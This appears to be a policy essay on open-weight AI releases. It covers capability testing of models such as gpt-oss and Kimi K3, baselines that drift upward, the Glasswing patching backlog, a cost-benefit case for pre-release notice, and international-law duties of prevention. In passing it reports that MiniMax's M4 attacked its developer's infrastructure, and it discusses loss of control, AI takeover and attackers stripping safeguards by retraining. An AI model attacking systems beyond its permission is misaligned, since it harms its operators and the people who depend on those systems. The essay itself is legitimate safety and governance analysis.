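Testers have weeks to study a model before its release, but people who download it can work on it for years. OpenAI expected training by an attacker to sharpen particular skills in gpt-oss rather than transform it, because the model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. The team also chose each answer by a vote among several copies of the model, which did not raise the scores. These are good reasons to think an attacker using the methods of 2025 would not have got much further. They don't cover methods, data or tools that appear later, and anyone who has the weights can use those.

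Other researchers weakened the Deep Ignorance models' protection a year after the original tests. Those tests were careful, but they could not include an attack that nobody had thought of yet.

The tests also differ from the dangerous tasks they represent. Most of OpenAI's biology questions were harmless substitutes for dangerous work, and its simulated networks were simpler than a company's real systems. For hacking, Wallace and colleagues treat a poor result as strong evidence that a model lacks important skills, but they don't treat a good result as proof of danger. An assessment is therefore most useful for clearing weak models. For a strong model, the developer must still decide how much margin to allow for what the tests missed. DeepSeek's safety margin addresses this in principle, but it has no stated figure. Thinking Machines lists the effect of uncertainty on a release decision as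 an open question.

### A baseline that moves

Each lab also chooses what to compare its model with. On SecureBio's tests, the retrained gpt-oss matched o3 and scored several points higher than DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI could truthfully have reported this as no advance on existing models or as the highest score yet for an open model. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, grants that OpenAI's approach may seem sensible, but objects that the baseline keeps changing and that the company follows its own internal rules without outside oversight. It adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations.

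Each stronger release raises the baseline against which the next one is judged. Suppose that with the open-weight models available one January, a moderately skilled attacker succeeds in 10 of every 100 attempts against some kind of target. Every lab publishes a model only if the most dangerous version its testers can make adds no more than 3 successes per 100 attempts to what the strongest open-weight model already allows. Ten labs publish in turn, and each model adds 2. All ten assessments correctly find that the release adds little, but after the tenth, the attacker succeeds in 30 of every 100 attempts, three times as often as in January.

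DeepSeek's lower tier boundary rises when open-weight models improve, and its upper boundary rises when closed models improve. If MiniMax publishes M4 and it becomes the strongest open-weight model at hacking, a DeepSeek model that is slightly weaker at hacking will count as L1 in that area. It will then need no red-line analysis for hacking, even if it would have needed one the month before.

A fixed baseline would stop the drift. If the labs had to measure every model against January's 10 and could go no higher than 13, the second release in the chain, at 14, would break the rule. The objection is that a fixed baseline would soon block releases that add no risk. Suppose one lab ignores the limit and publishes the model at 14. A second lab with an equally capable model would have to hold it back, although attackers could already download the first. Its users would lose a useful model without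 anyone being safer. Defences also change. Once software makers have fixed the flaws that the model exploits, it may score below even January's 10, and a rule that still used its old score would block it needlessly.

That reply is convincing for a model no stronger than one already available. It doesn't address the chain of releases in which each model is a little stronger than the last. OpenAI asked how gpt-oss compared with other open models, a baseline that moves with every release, and whether it reached the High level, which doesn't change when a rival publishes. Thinking Machines based its decision on Inkling mainly on the comparison with existing open-weight models, and it expects to need a different approach as its models near the frontier. DeepSeek's red lines apply only from L2 upwards. Once another company has published a model that crosses one, DeepSeek can release a slightly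 weaker model after the ordinary assessment.

Someone could track the total's growth only by running the same tests on each new model, against current defences, and comparing the latest figure with January's. A lab has little reason to do this for its competitors' models, and cannot test them before they are public.

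## What would governments and defenders gain from advance warning?

Government testers can examine a lab's model before its weights are public if the lab sells a hosted version first. In July 2026, two testing bodies examined Kimi K3 this way in a week. A longer experiment began in April, when Anthropic let software makers use a powerful hacking model months before anyone could download one as capable. The two cases suggest that a rough test takes days and fixing a particular flaw takes weeks. Clearing the backlog of flaws that a strong model can find takes far longer than a month, and building defences against a new pathogen takes years.

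### A week with Kimi K3

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, seven days after the hosted launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Moonshot later released them, as TechInformed confirms. CAISI evaluated an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, only after Moonshot had released its weights on 6 November 2025.

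The first test of Kimi K3 used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The benchmark gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far the model gets towards taking control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking, and an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

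The second test, called The Last Ones, simulated a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards didn't prevent it from trying.

The institutes' evaluation was quick, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network has no defenders or penalties for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route for the attacker. Testing the hosted version also can't show what capabilities an attacker could add by retraining the weights. But the results are consistent with a separate test. Irregular's *Assessing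 Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the model much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but recorded no verified success on the harder of its two sets of challenges.

The result was mostly reassuring. Some officials in Washington were suggesting emergency powers that month, and the assessment gave readers good reason not to treat 27 July as an emergency.

If the result had been alarming, the two governments would have had four days to respond and no authority over Moonshot, a company in Beijing. They could have asked Moonshot to wait, or asked the Chinese government to step in. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop a Chinese company from releasing weights, by law or by other means. He infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Chinese officials did not see an unacceptable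 risk. A foreign government that wanted to change their minds would need evidence before the company uploaded the weights.

Moonshot gave similar notice of the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, due on 4 November, but the British result came out on 8 December, about five weeks after that date. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the model with Anthropic's closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match the Anthropic model, although neither completed the hardest network. Officials may have had earlier, unpublished results, but the public saw test results for the weaker Kimi model before its release and for the stronger one afterwards, despite nearly the same notice each time. Notice only helps if testers have the staff, access and tests ready when it arrives.

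### What defenders fixed in seven months

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic had not released this closed model to the public because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. The partners could run the model on their own code, which is far more than a notification would give them, so Glasswing should give a generous estimate of what defenders can do with a warning.

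Anthropic and its partners found flaws very quickly. By 22 May, they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects and by May had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to design the fixes. Companies that used another Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster largely because the companies did not have to go through outside volunteers.

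The May figures came when maintainers still had most of the customary 90 days before publication. The gap between reports and patches has since grown. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, about one for every eight reports. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September. Both counts leave out what partners such as Mozilla fixed in their own products, and some maintainers ship fixes without announcing them. But even by the higher count, thousands of reported flaws remained open after seven months.

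VulnCheck also doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic suggested. It traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. This counts against the more dramatic claims about Mythos, but it is weak evidence about the future. Few attackers had a comparable model for most of that time, and defenders probably fixed some of the flaws before attackers could exploit them.

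False alarms also take up maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

Maintainers can patch a typical serious flaw within two weeks of receiving a report. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company then generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. The whole process takes about six weeks for one flaw, which is longer than a thirty-day notice period. It also wouldn't start when the notice was filed. Maintainers wouldn't know which code to fix from a notice that a strong hacking model will be released on 1 March, so someone would first have to use that model, or one like it, to look for flaws.

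Briefings are easier to arrange. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations were being added to the project, including some in power, water and healthcare. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, the company was also preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, a group of financial regulators from many countries, at the request of the governor of the Bank of England. A bank or hospital that hears of a release a month ahead can bring forward software updates, require a second proof of identity at login and keep better records of activity on its network. These measures help against flaws that nobody has found yet, but they are standard advice that any hospital should follow anyway, so notice mainly adds a deadline.

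### Is the lag already a warning?

Open-weight models trail closed ones, so defenders usually see a new hacking ability in a closed model months before anyone can download a model that has it. If that is enough warning, a filing thirty days before each release would add little.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the lag by matching two open-weight models with closed models that performed about as well and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI considers the network evidence weaker because it had fewer networks than tasks, and it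 thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up for them.

Barry reached a similar estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used an index from the research group Epoch AI and found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. AISI's December comparison suggests that the gap has broadly held.

A month is short compared with that lag. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace held, a lag of four to seven months would mean that the best closed models could handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as the best open ones. Holding back an open model for one more month would make a difference of about 16% in task length.

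The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Writing shortly afterwards, in June, Uren (2026) read this in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* as an admission that nobody could restrict such skills to well-meaning users any longer, and he agreed. On that view, defenders have already been warned and should start preparing.

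The argument is mostly right about general preparation against hacking. Nearly seven months passed between the start of Glasswing and the release date for Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Twelve days' notice was unlikely to protect a company that had ignored the news about Mythos throughout that time.

But defenders can't tell from the lag when a particular model will be released. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the Mythos class within six to twelve months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were due about five months later. If the model's match with Mythos 5 on AISI's networks is a fair guide, the first open-weight model of that class was due before the earliest date in the forecast. A hospital could keep extra security staff on call for the fortnight around a known release, but not for half a year. Defenders also can't use an average lag to predict a sudden jump by one lab.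 AISI cautioned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large advances that closed ones had made that spring.

Most defenders also saw those advances but could not use them. Glasswing had about 200 partners after its expansion in June, while Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced tools. Anthropic has since widened access through a three-tier system, but Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* quotes experts who still see repairs as the bottleneck.

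Price is another reason to examine the particular model. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task with the closed Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Defenders could already tell from the older closed model that such tasks were possible, but not that an attacker would soon be able to run more than forty times as many attempts for the same money.

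### Biology

Relying on the lag is much harder to justify in biology. AISI's estimate covers hacking only, and the institute warns against applying it to other abilities. Even if the lag were the same, six months would not be enough. Anthropic worries that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials. It expects a defence to take years, drawing on the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use.

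With a month's notice, a health ministry could brief hospital laboratories on what to look for, but it could not design, test and manufacture a vaccine. Notice would reduce the biological danger mainly if it led the developer to change the release, so a government that could not influence the release would gain very little protection from it. The developer could, for instance, delete a virology module from the model, give access only to vetted researchers or decide not to publish.

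Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues for waiting. It estimates that closed models are about six months ahead, and uses this lead mainly to argue that the danger of AI systems seizing power through open weights is limited, because the closed systems, if trustworthy, could spend those months warning people and preparing. For criminals and terrorists, it argues instead that governments dislike paying to prevent disasters but react strongly to small ones, so the first serious crime committed with an open-weight model would lead to restrictions before anything much worse happened.

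The essay argues that this holds even for biological attacks. The median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state biological attacks is zero, and classic agents such as anthrax don't scale to mass killing. AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and an attack at the earlier stage would prompt a ban. The essay acknowledges that this argument has a serious weakness, because biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between those two stages.

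Restrictions imposed after an attack would also come too late to contain the model the attacker used. If capabilities grow in small steps, a moderately dangerous model stays in circulation but the next one is held back, an outcome the essay knowingly accepts. If they grow in large steps, the model that provokes the ban could already be able to help cause a catastrophe. These outcomes differ so much that I would not want a government to rely on the steps being small.

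### When a month's wait pays

Suppose, using invented figures, that open access to a new model is worth 100 a year to society, and that delaying the release by a month would reduce that value by 8. There is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous and its release would cause harm of 2,000, so the expected loss is 40. If the lab releases the model at once, society can expect to gain 100 minus 40, or 60.

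Now suppose that a government office uses the month to test the model and can block the release for the rest of the year. The test catches 60% of dangerous models, which cuts the expected loss by 24, from 40 to 16. It also wrongly stops 5% of safe models, so it stops 6.1% of all models. Each would still have been worth 92 after the delay, so stopping them reduces the average benefit by 5.6. The delay itself reduces it by 8, for a total of 13.6. Waiting therefore leaves society 10.4 better off.

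The answer reverses if existing models already let people do nine tenths of the harm. The release then adds a risk of 4 instead of 40. The test prevents 2.4 of that, while the losses from the delay and the blocked models stay the same.

| | All of the harm is new | One tenth of the harm is new |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from the release | 40 | 4 |
| Harm the test prevents | 24 | 2.4 |
| Cost of the delay | 8 | 8 |
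| Value lost when the test stops a model | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Net gain from waiting | 10.4 | −11.2 |

With these figures, waiting is worthwhile only if at least about 57% of the harm is new. In the second column, the policy would do more harm than good even if the lab had already planned to run a hosted service for that month. The delay would then cause no loss, but blocked models would cause a loss of 6.1 while preventing harm of 2.4.

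An office that can receive notice and impose the wait but cannot block a release loses no value to mistaken refusals, but all the benefit has to come from what defenders do during the wait. In the first column, they would have to prevent a fifth of the expected harm to offset the 8 lost to delay. That looks ambitious for one month, given how slowly open-source maintainers got through the Glasswing reports. In the second column, they could prevent all of the harm and still not offset the loss from delay. But if the notice runs alongside a hosted phase that the lab had already planned, as with Kimi K3, the loss is close to zero and even a small improvement in defence would justify the notice.

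The office can't know which column a model belongs in until someone has tested it. Testing the hosted version for a few days could give a first indication of its hacking ability. The office could then ask for a full month only when a model appeared to be considerably more capable than those people can already download.

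## Does international law already require notice of a release that reaches every country?

No AI treaty requires China to tell Brazil that a company in Beijing is about to publish a model's weights. Brazil would have to base any claim to notice on an older, more general rule, the duty of prevention. This rule requires a state to take diligent measures against significant harm to other states from activities under its jurisdiction or control. It grew out of disputes over factory fumes, naval mines and shared rivers, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies beyond them.

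### Fumes, mines and a procedure

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, Canada, damaged land across the border in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may permit its territory to be used in a way that causes such damage in another state, when the injury is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. The International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, extended the idea beyond pollution in 1949, in a case about British warships that hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and should have given warning. It held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

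The most detailed version of the duty is the International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of draft articles by a UN body of legal experts. They deal with lawful activities that carry a risk of harm abroad. If a company wants to build a chemical works near a border, for example, the state where it will stand, which the articles call the state of origin, must require the company to get permission first. Before deciding, the state must have the possible harm abroad assessed. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, it must notify the states likely to be affected and send them the technical information behind the assessment. It must then hold off its decision until they reply, for up to six months. Any of them can ask for consultations, which both sides must conduct in good faith. If the talks fail, the state of origin may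 still approve the works, though it must take the other states' interests into account.

Applied to a release of weights, this would combine a licence at home with assessment, notice, a waiting period and consultation abroad. A state that receives no notice can also start the process itself by sending a documented request that sets out reasonable grounds for suspecting a risk. If the British and American test of Kimi K3 in July had found something alarming, the two governments could have attached the findings to such a request.

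In the consultations, the states weigh how likely and how preventable the harm is against the value of the activity. They also consider the standards the affected states apply to similar activities at home. The Commission does not treat this factor as decisive, but a government that lets its own companies publish the weights of equally capable models without checks would have trouble demanding them from others.

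The state of origin must exercise due diligence, but it need not guarantee that no harm will occur. The Commission describes due diligence as the care expected of a good government, which means having suitable laws, enforcing them and keeping up with technology. The more dangerous the activity, the more care the state must take. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had not exercised due diligence in regulating the industry.

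### Which parts bind

The articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* by Pemmaraju (2023), who was the International Law Commission's rapporteur on the subject. The Commission's own record, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. The articles therefore bind a state only where they match customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law. Customary law binds every state, and the Court's rulings are the best guide to what it contains.

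*Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) concerned Uruguay's approval of paper-pulp mills on the river that forms its border with Argentina. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to co-operate with Argentina while the plans were developing, but not its substantive duties to protect the river. Those duties came from a 1975 treaty between the two countries, so the finding has little bearing on states without such a treaty. The ruling mattered more widely because the Court also recognised environmental impact assessment as a duty under general international law (Payne, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, 2010).

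The Court set out the full sequence of duties in 2015, in two joined cases about Nicaragua's dredging of the San Juan River and a road that Costa Rica had built beside it. A state must first find out whether a planned activity carries a risk of significant cross-border harm. If it does, the state must carry out an assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the other state in good faith, where this is necessary to decide on precautions. The Court found that Nicaragua's dredging carried no such risk, so the general rule did not require Nicaragua to carry out an assessment or notify Costa Rica. It also found that Costa Rica should have assessed its road but had not.

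The third ruling is the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. An advisory opinion does not bind states directly, but it sets out the Court's view of the law. This one includes risk assessment among the elements of due diligence, along with notifying and consulting other states "as appropriate".

| Step | 2001 draft articles | Custom, as the Court has stated it |
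|---|---|---|
| Control at home | The state must require prior permission | Appropriate rules, vigilant enforcement and administrative control |
| Assessment | Before permission, covering harm abroad | Required where an activity risks significant cross-border environmental harm |
| Notice | Timely, with the technical information | Required if the assessment confirms the risk and precautions depend on it |
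| Waiting | Up to six months for a reply | No fixed period |
| Consultation | At any concerned state's request, with no veto | In good faith, on the same conditions as notice, with no veto |

All three rulings concern the environment. To apply any of this to a release of weights, a lawyer has to argue by analogy.

### Jurisdiction and risk

Jurisdiction is the easiest part of the analogy. An upload from Beijing takes place on Chinese territory, which the Commission treats as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction. It doesn't matter that Moonshot is a private company, because the articles cover private activities and require the state to set up and apply a regulatory framework. If the file goes to Hugging Face, which is headquartered in New York, the United States also has jurisdiction over part of the activity. Under the articles, both states should then comply individually and, where appropriate,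 jointly. Jurisdiction is harder to assign for collectives and anonymous uploaders.

A more awkward problem is that the articles were written for continuing activities. They apply even if a safe activity becomes dangerous later. The Commission's example is a reservoir that becomes risky to operate after an earthquake damages it, and the state can stop that operation. If someone finds a new way to draw dangerous skills out of a model released two years earlier, other people already have copies and the state of origin can stop very little. It therefore has to do nearly all of its prevention before the release. This makes early diligence more important, but it is no reason to think the duty does not apply.

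Whether a release carries enough risk depends on the model. The Commission combines probability with severity, so both a high chance of significant harm and a low chance of disaster count. "Significant" means more than detectable, and the harm can be to people, property or the environment. The standard is what a properly informed observer would have seen, so a developer's underestimate of its model's risk is no defense for the state.

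There is a respectable case that the strongest models pose a high enough risk. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on the British institute's simulated networks. As Völkerrechtsblog points out, the Court agreed in its climate opinion that a state falls short of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications" of serious or irreversible harm. If the same standard applied to AI, a government that refused to look at such test results would have a weak claim to due diligence.

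The Court's reasoning on climate weakens a defence that a state of origin would raise, that its company's release adds very little to what people can already do with other models. The Court held that a risk of significant harm can arise from the cumulative effect of acts by many states and private actors, even if nobody can work out each one's share. States must therefore assess the combined effect of the activities they plan. In the earlier example of ten releases, every state of origin would have to consider the tripling of attackers' success rate as well as its own release's small share of that increase.

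But the Court relied on reports from the UN's climate panel and considered the risk to the climate "indisputably established". The *International AI Safety Report* is a first attempt at a similar assessment for AI, and researchers still disagree about how much danger open weights add. Most open-weight models are far less capable than frontier models, so the risk from releasing them would not reach the threshold.

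### A stockpile of weapons

The 2001 articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission explains the phrase using the example of a weapons stockpile. The articles cover the risk that the explosives will go off by accident and damage a neighbouring country, because that risk follows from the nature of the material. They do not cover the use of the weapons in a war, which would result from a government's policy decision.

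A model's weights are much more like weapons that someone may use than explosives that may go off, because they injure nobody unless someone runs the model, chooses a target and decides to attack. So on a plain reading, misuse of an open-weight model falls outside the articles, even if the attack causes physical harm, such as a hospital losing power.

One argument for a wider reading is that the Commission set the limit to keep its topic manageable. It wanted to leave out harm from states' monetary, social and economic policies, which have little in common with publishing a model that can hack. Another argument is that customary law is wider than the draft. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) argues this for AI in general, citing cases in which states or judges treated non-physical harm as relevant, including lost revenue, the cost of relocating people and anxiety about nuclear damage.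 On Coco and Dias's view, a state could breach the duty by allowing someone on its territory to run an AI disinformation campaign against another country's population.

Coco and Dias offer thin evidence for a step this large. They quote a Commission rapporteur who wrote in 1983 that nobody had intended to confine the topic to ecology. But in the same sentence the rapporteur seems to assume that the topic was physical uses of territory, which supports extending it to weapons but not to files. Coco and Dias also wrote their chapter in July 2021, when open-weight models were far less capable than they are now, and their examples are mostly of people using AI systems rather than publishing them.

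Loss of control would fit the articles better than misuse does. Suppose a released model attacked a foreign power grid, as MiniMax's M4 attacked its developer's infrastructure, and nobody had directed it to. The harm would then come from the model's own properties, much as an explosion comes from the explosives, and not from a person's decision to attack. Someone would still have had to start the model, however, and a court might refuse to call software physical.

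### Harm done by someone else

For misuse, the Corfu Channel case is a better starting point than the 2001 articles, because its rule does not require physical consequences and concerns what a state lets other people do.

An older dispute resembles a release even more closely. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which then attacked Northern merchant ships for the Confederacy. In 1872 an arbitral tribunal held Britain responsible, although the British government had taken no part in the attacks. Britain had argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. According to the International Law Commission, the tribunal objected that this overlooked a neutral state's obligation to change its laws when they were insufficient. By the same reasoning, a government today could not excuse itself by saying it had no legal power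 over a release. However, the tribunal was applying wartime neutrality rules that both sides had accepted for the case.

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the Partnership on AI, applies the duty to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It concludes that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow people to develop and deploy agents on their territory, including care against misuse by private actors. The "arguably" is warranted because, as the article also notes, state responsibility usually arises only for foreseeable harm and no central body enforces it.

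Foreseeability is a serious obstacle. Albania could have known about a particular minefield in its own waters. A government that approves a release knows that some users will probably misuse the model, but not who, where or when. Coco and Dias accept that a state is responsible for what it should have known as well as for what it knew. But their example is a company that uses facial-recognition software abroad on ethnic groups the software was not trained to recognise, where the harm is a predictable failure of the company's own system and involves no independent criminal.

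The Corfu Channel rule is also hard to apply here because it concerns acts that come from the state's own territory. If a criminal in one country uses a Chinese model to attack a hospital in another, only the model's upload took place in China, and the upload violated nobody's rights. Some lawyers doubt that the case supports a duty this general. A blog post, *a general obligation of due diligence* (2024), calls the obligation "purported" and questions whether it gives rise to duties that apply automatically to every kind of activity.

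Even when the harm is an accident, the law on foreign developers is unclear. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) imagines a Southeast Asian firm whose medical chatbot, built on Meta's Llama, gives patients false information. The firm's liability is fairly clear, but the foreign developer's is "legally unsettled", and the developer's government is one step further from the harm.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, avoid the problem of causation by starting from human rights. They argue that the right to life, together with the principle that states should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing irreversible harm, obliges states to regulate AI's existential risks. They accept that no legal framework for this exists yet. If they are right, a state must regulate frontier developers, but it does not necessarily have to tell other governments about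 a release.

### When everyone is a neighbour

Under the 2001 articles, notice goes to the states "likely to be affected", such as the countries downstream of a polluted river. For a release of model weights, that means every state in the world, because people in every country can use the model and attackers can reach victims in every country.

That makes the procedure hard to operate. Any of more than 190 states could ask for consultations, and a rival government would have every reason to take the full six months to reply. If China had waited that long before allowing the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model would have been about eight months behind the closed frontier instead of two. China would also have had to send all those states the information behind its assessment, which for a hacking model might include the kinds of flaw the model exploits best. The articles let a state withhold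 information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, but a notice without that information might contain little beyond the release date.

The contrary argument is that a state hardly needs to identify the affected states if a release affects all of them. The Commission expected that a state of origin would sometimes fail to identify every affected state in advance, and it required the state to notify the rest as soon as it could. An incomplete list therefore doesn't excuse a state from giving notice, although notice given after the weights are public does little good. The Corfu Channel case is an earlier example of a duty to give general notice. The Court said that Albania should have announced the minefield for the benefit of shipping in general, as well as warning the approaching British ships.

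Some states raised a similar objection in the climate proceedings before the International Court of Justice. They argued that the duty of prevention covers direct harm from one country to another, and that climate change is too cumulative and too global to fit. The Court described climate change as a "quintessentially universal risk", still applied the duty, and called the standard of diligence "stringent". So a release is not outside the duty merely because it reaches every country. But the Court also concluded that states must avert this kind of risk through a co-ordinated and co-operative response, which is a looser obligation than the written exchange between neighbouring states in the 2001 articles.

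It is less clear to whom a state would owe such a duty. The Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, adopted a resolution on harm to areas that belong to no state, such as the high seas. The resolution defines a class of obligations "owed to the international community as a whole". If the duty to prevent harm from AI belonged to that class, any government could object to a missing assessment without showing that it was in special danger. But the resolution concerns the environment and is not binding.

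*Duty to Notify an Impending Disaster on Earth and in Outer Space* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2025) examines the duties of states that learn of a coming disaster they did not cause, such as an earthquake abroad or a collision between other countries' satellites. Dasgupta and Gupta find that only the state where a disaster originates has a well-established duty to notify, and argue that a wider duty to warn the international community is still emerging. With open weights, the state that learns most about a model may not be the one it comes from. If Britain's testers found a dangerous capability in a Chinese model, no established rule would oblige Britain to tell Brazil.

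### The comparison with solar geoengineering

Lawyers have debated the same problem for solar geoengineering. One country's aircraft could cool the whole planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, perhaps disrupting the monsoon elsewhere. Sulyok's *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* (2025) describes three ways to read the duty of prevention in such a case. Under the strictest reading, a state may not deploy the technology unless it can exclude cross-border harm with certainty. Under the middle reading, it may deploy the technology if it observes certain safeguards. The Commission's 2021 guidelines on the atmosphere list prudence and caution, full disclosure, and an impact assessment. Under the weakest, the technology is lawful and the state only has to limit and repair its side effects. Sulyok rejects the weakest reading because it removes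 the duty's preventive element.

The strictest reading would rule out every capable open-weight release, since nobody can exclude misuse with certainty. But custom depends on what states do and believe to be lawful, and several governments let their companies publish strong models without any sign that they think the law forbids it. The weakest reading offers little protection because the state of origin cannot withdraw the weights once harm begins. The middle reading comes close to requiring prior notification, since it lets a developer publish after someone has assessed the risk and the state has disclosed the planned release.

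Geoengineering differs from a release of weights in that particles in the atmosphere alter every country's weather by themselves, whereas weights do harm mostly through the people who run them. Geoengineering therefore passes the test of physical consequences, which misuse of a model seems to fail. Even so, states have not agreed on rules for geoengineering. In 2024 Switzerland withdrew a UN proposal that would only have furthered research on the subject, after African countries objected.

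Sulyok also reports that no court has found a breach of the preventive side of the duty where no harm had occurred. Coco and Dias go further and hold that a breach requires harm. In the closest thing to a counterexample, the Court found that Costa Rica had broken general international law by not assessing a road's risks before building it, even though Nicaragua failed to prove that the road had caused it significant harm. A government that wanted to challenge a release before it caused harm would therefore do better to complain about a missing assessment than about the release itself.

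### How much of the duty fits a release today

A reasonable reading of customary international law requires a government to know when a company on its territory is about to release a frontier model, to have laws that let it act, and to make sure that someone has assessed the risk to people abroad. No court has applied the law to AI in this way.

The claim that a state must notify other governments before a release is weaker. A state making it would need an assessment that confirmed a significant risk, and would have to persuade a court that the duty covers harm done by independent criminals using software. No ruling has made the six-month wait part of customary international law, even for factories. ICT4Peace (2026) proposes a new binding agreement, limited to extreme cross-border risks from the most capable systems. It would establish by treaty a duty that lawyers must now argue for by analogy.

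Existing law matters most when a government already has evidence that a release is dangerous. Suppose a ministry receives a filing before a release, and the attached tests show that the model, once retrained, can take over hospital networks. The ministry could no longer call the danger unforeseeable. If it told nobody and an attack followed, the victim's government would have the strongest case that current law allows. A ministry that tried to avoid this risk by not asking for filings would have a poor defence, because under the 2001 articles a state should look for dangerous activities on its territory, and on Coco and Dias's reading it is also responsible for what it should have known.

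## How have notice rules worked for other things that cannot be taken back?

Seeds from a modified crop can spread beyond the farmer's field, and nobody can unpublish source code or an experimental method once others have copied it. People have therefore had to decide who should be notified of such things, and how early. The duty of prevention leaves much of this open to argument. Four more specific arrangements each have a known sender and recipient. They range from an email that nobody has to answer to a government's right to refuse a shipment.

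### Modified organisms

The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2000), a treaty under the Convention on Biological Diversity, covers living modified organisms, which are organisms with a new combination of genes created through modern biotechnology. If a company wants to ship modified maize seed to Kenya to be planted there for the first time, the exporting state must notify Kenya's designated authority in writing before the first shipment, or require the exporter to do so. The exporting state's law must also require the exporter's information to be accurate.

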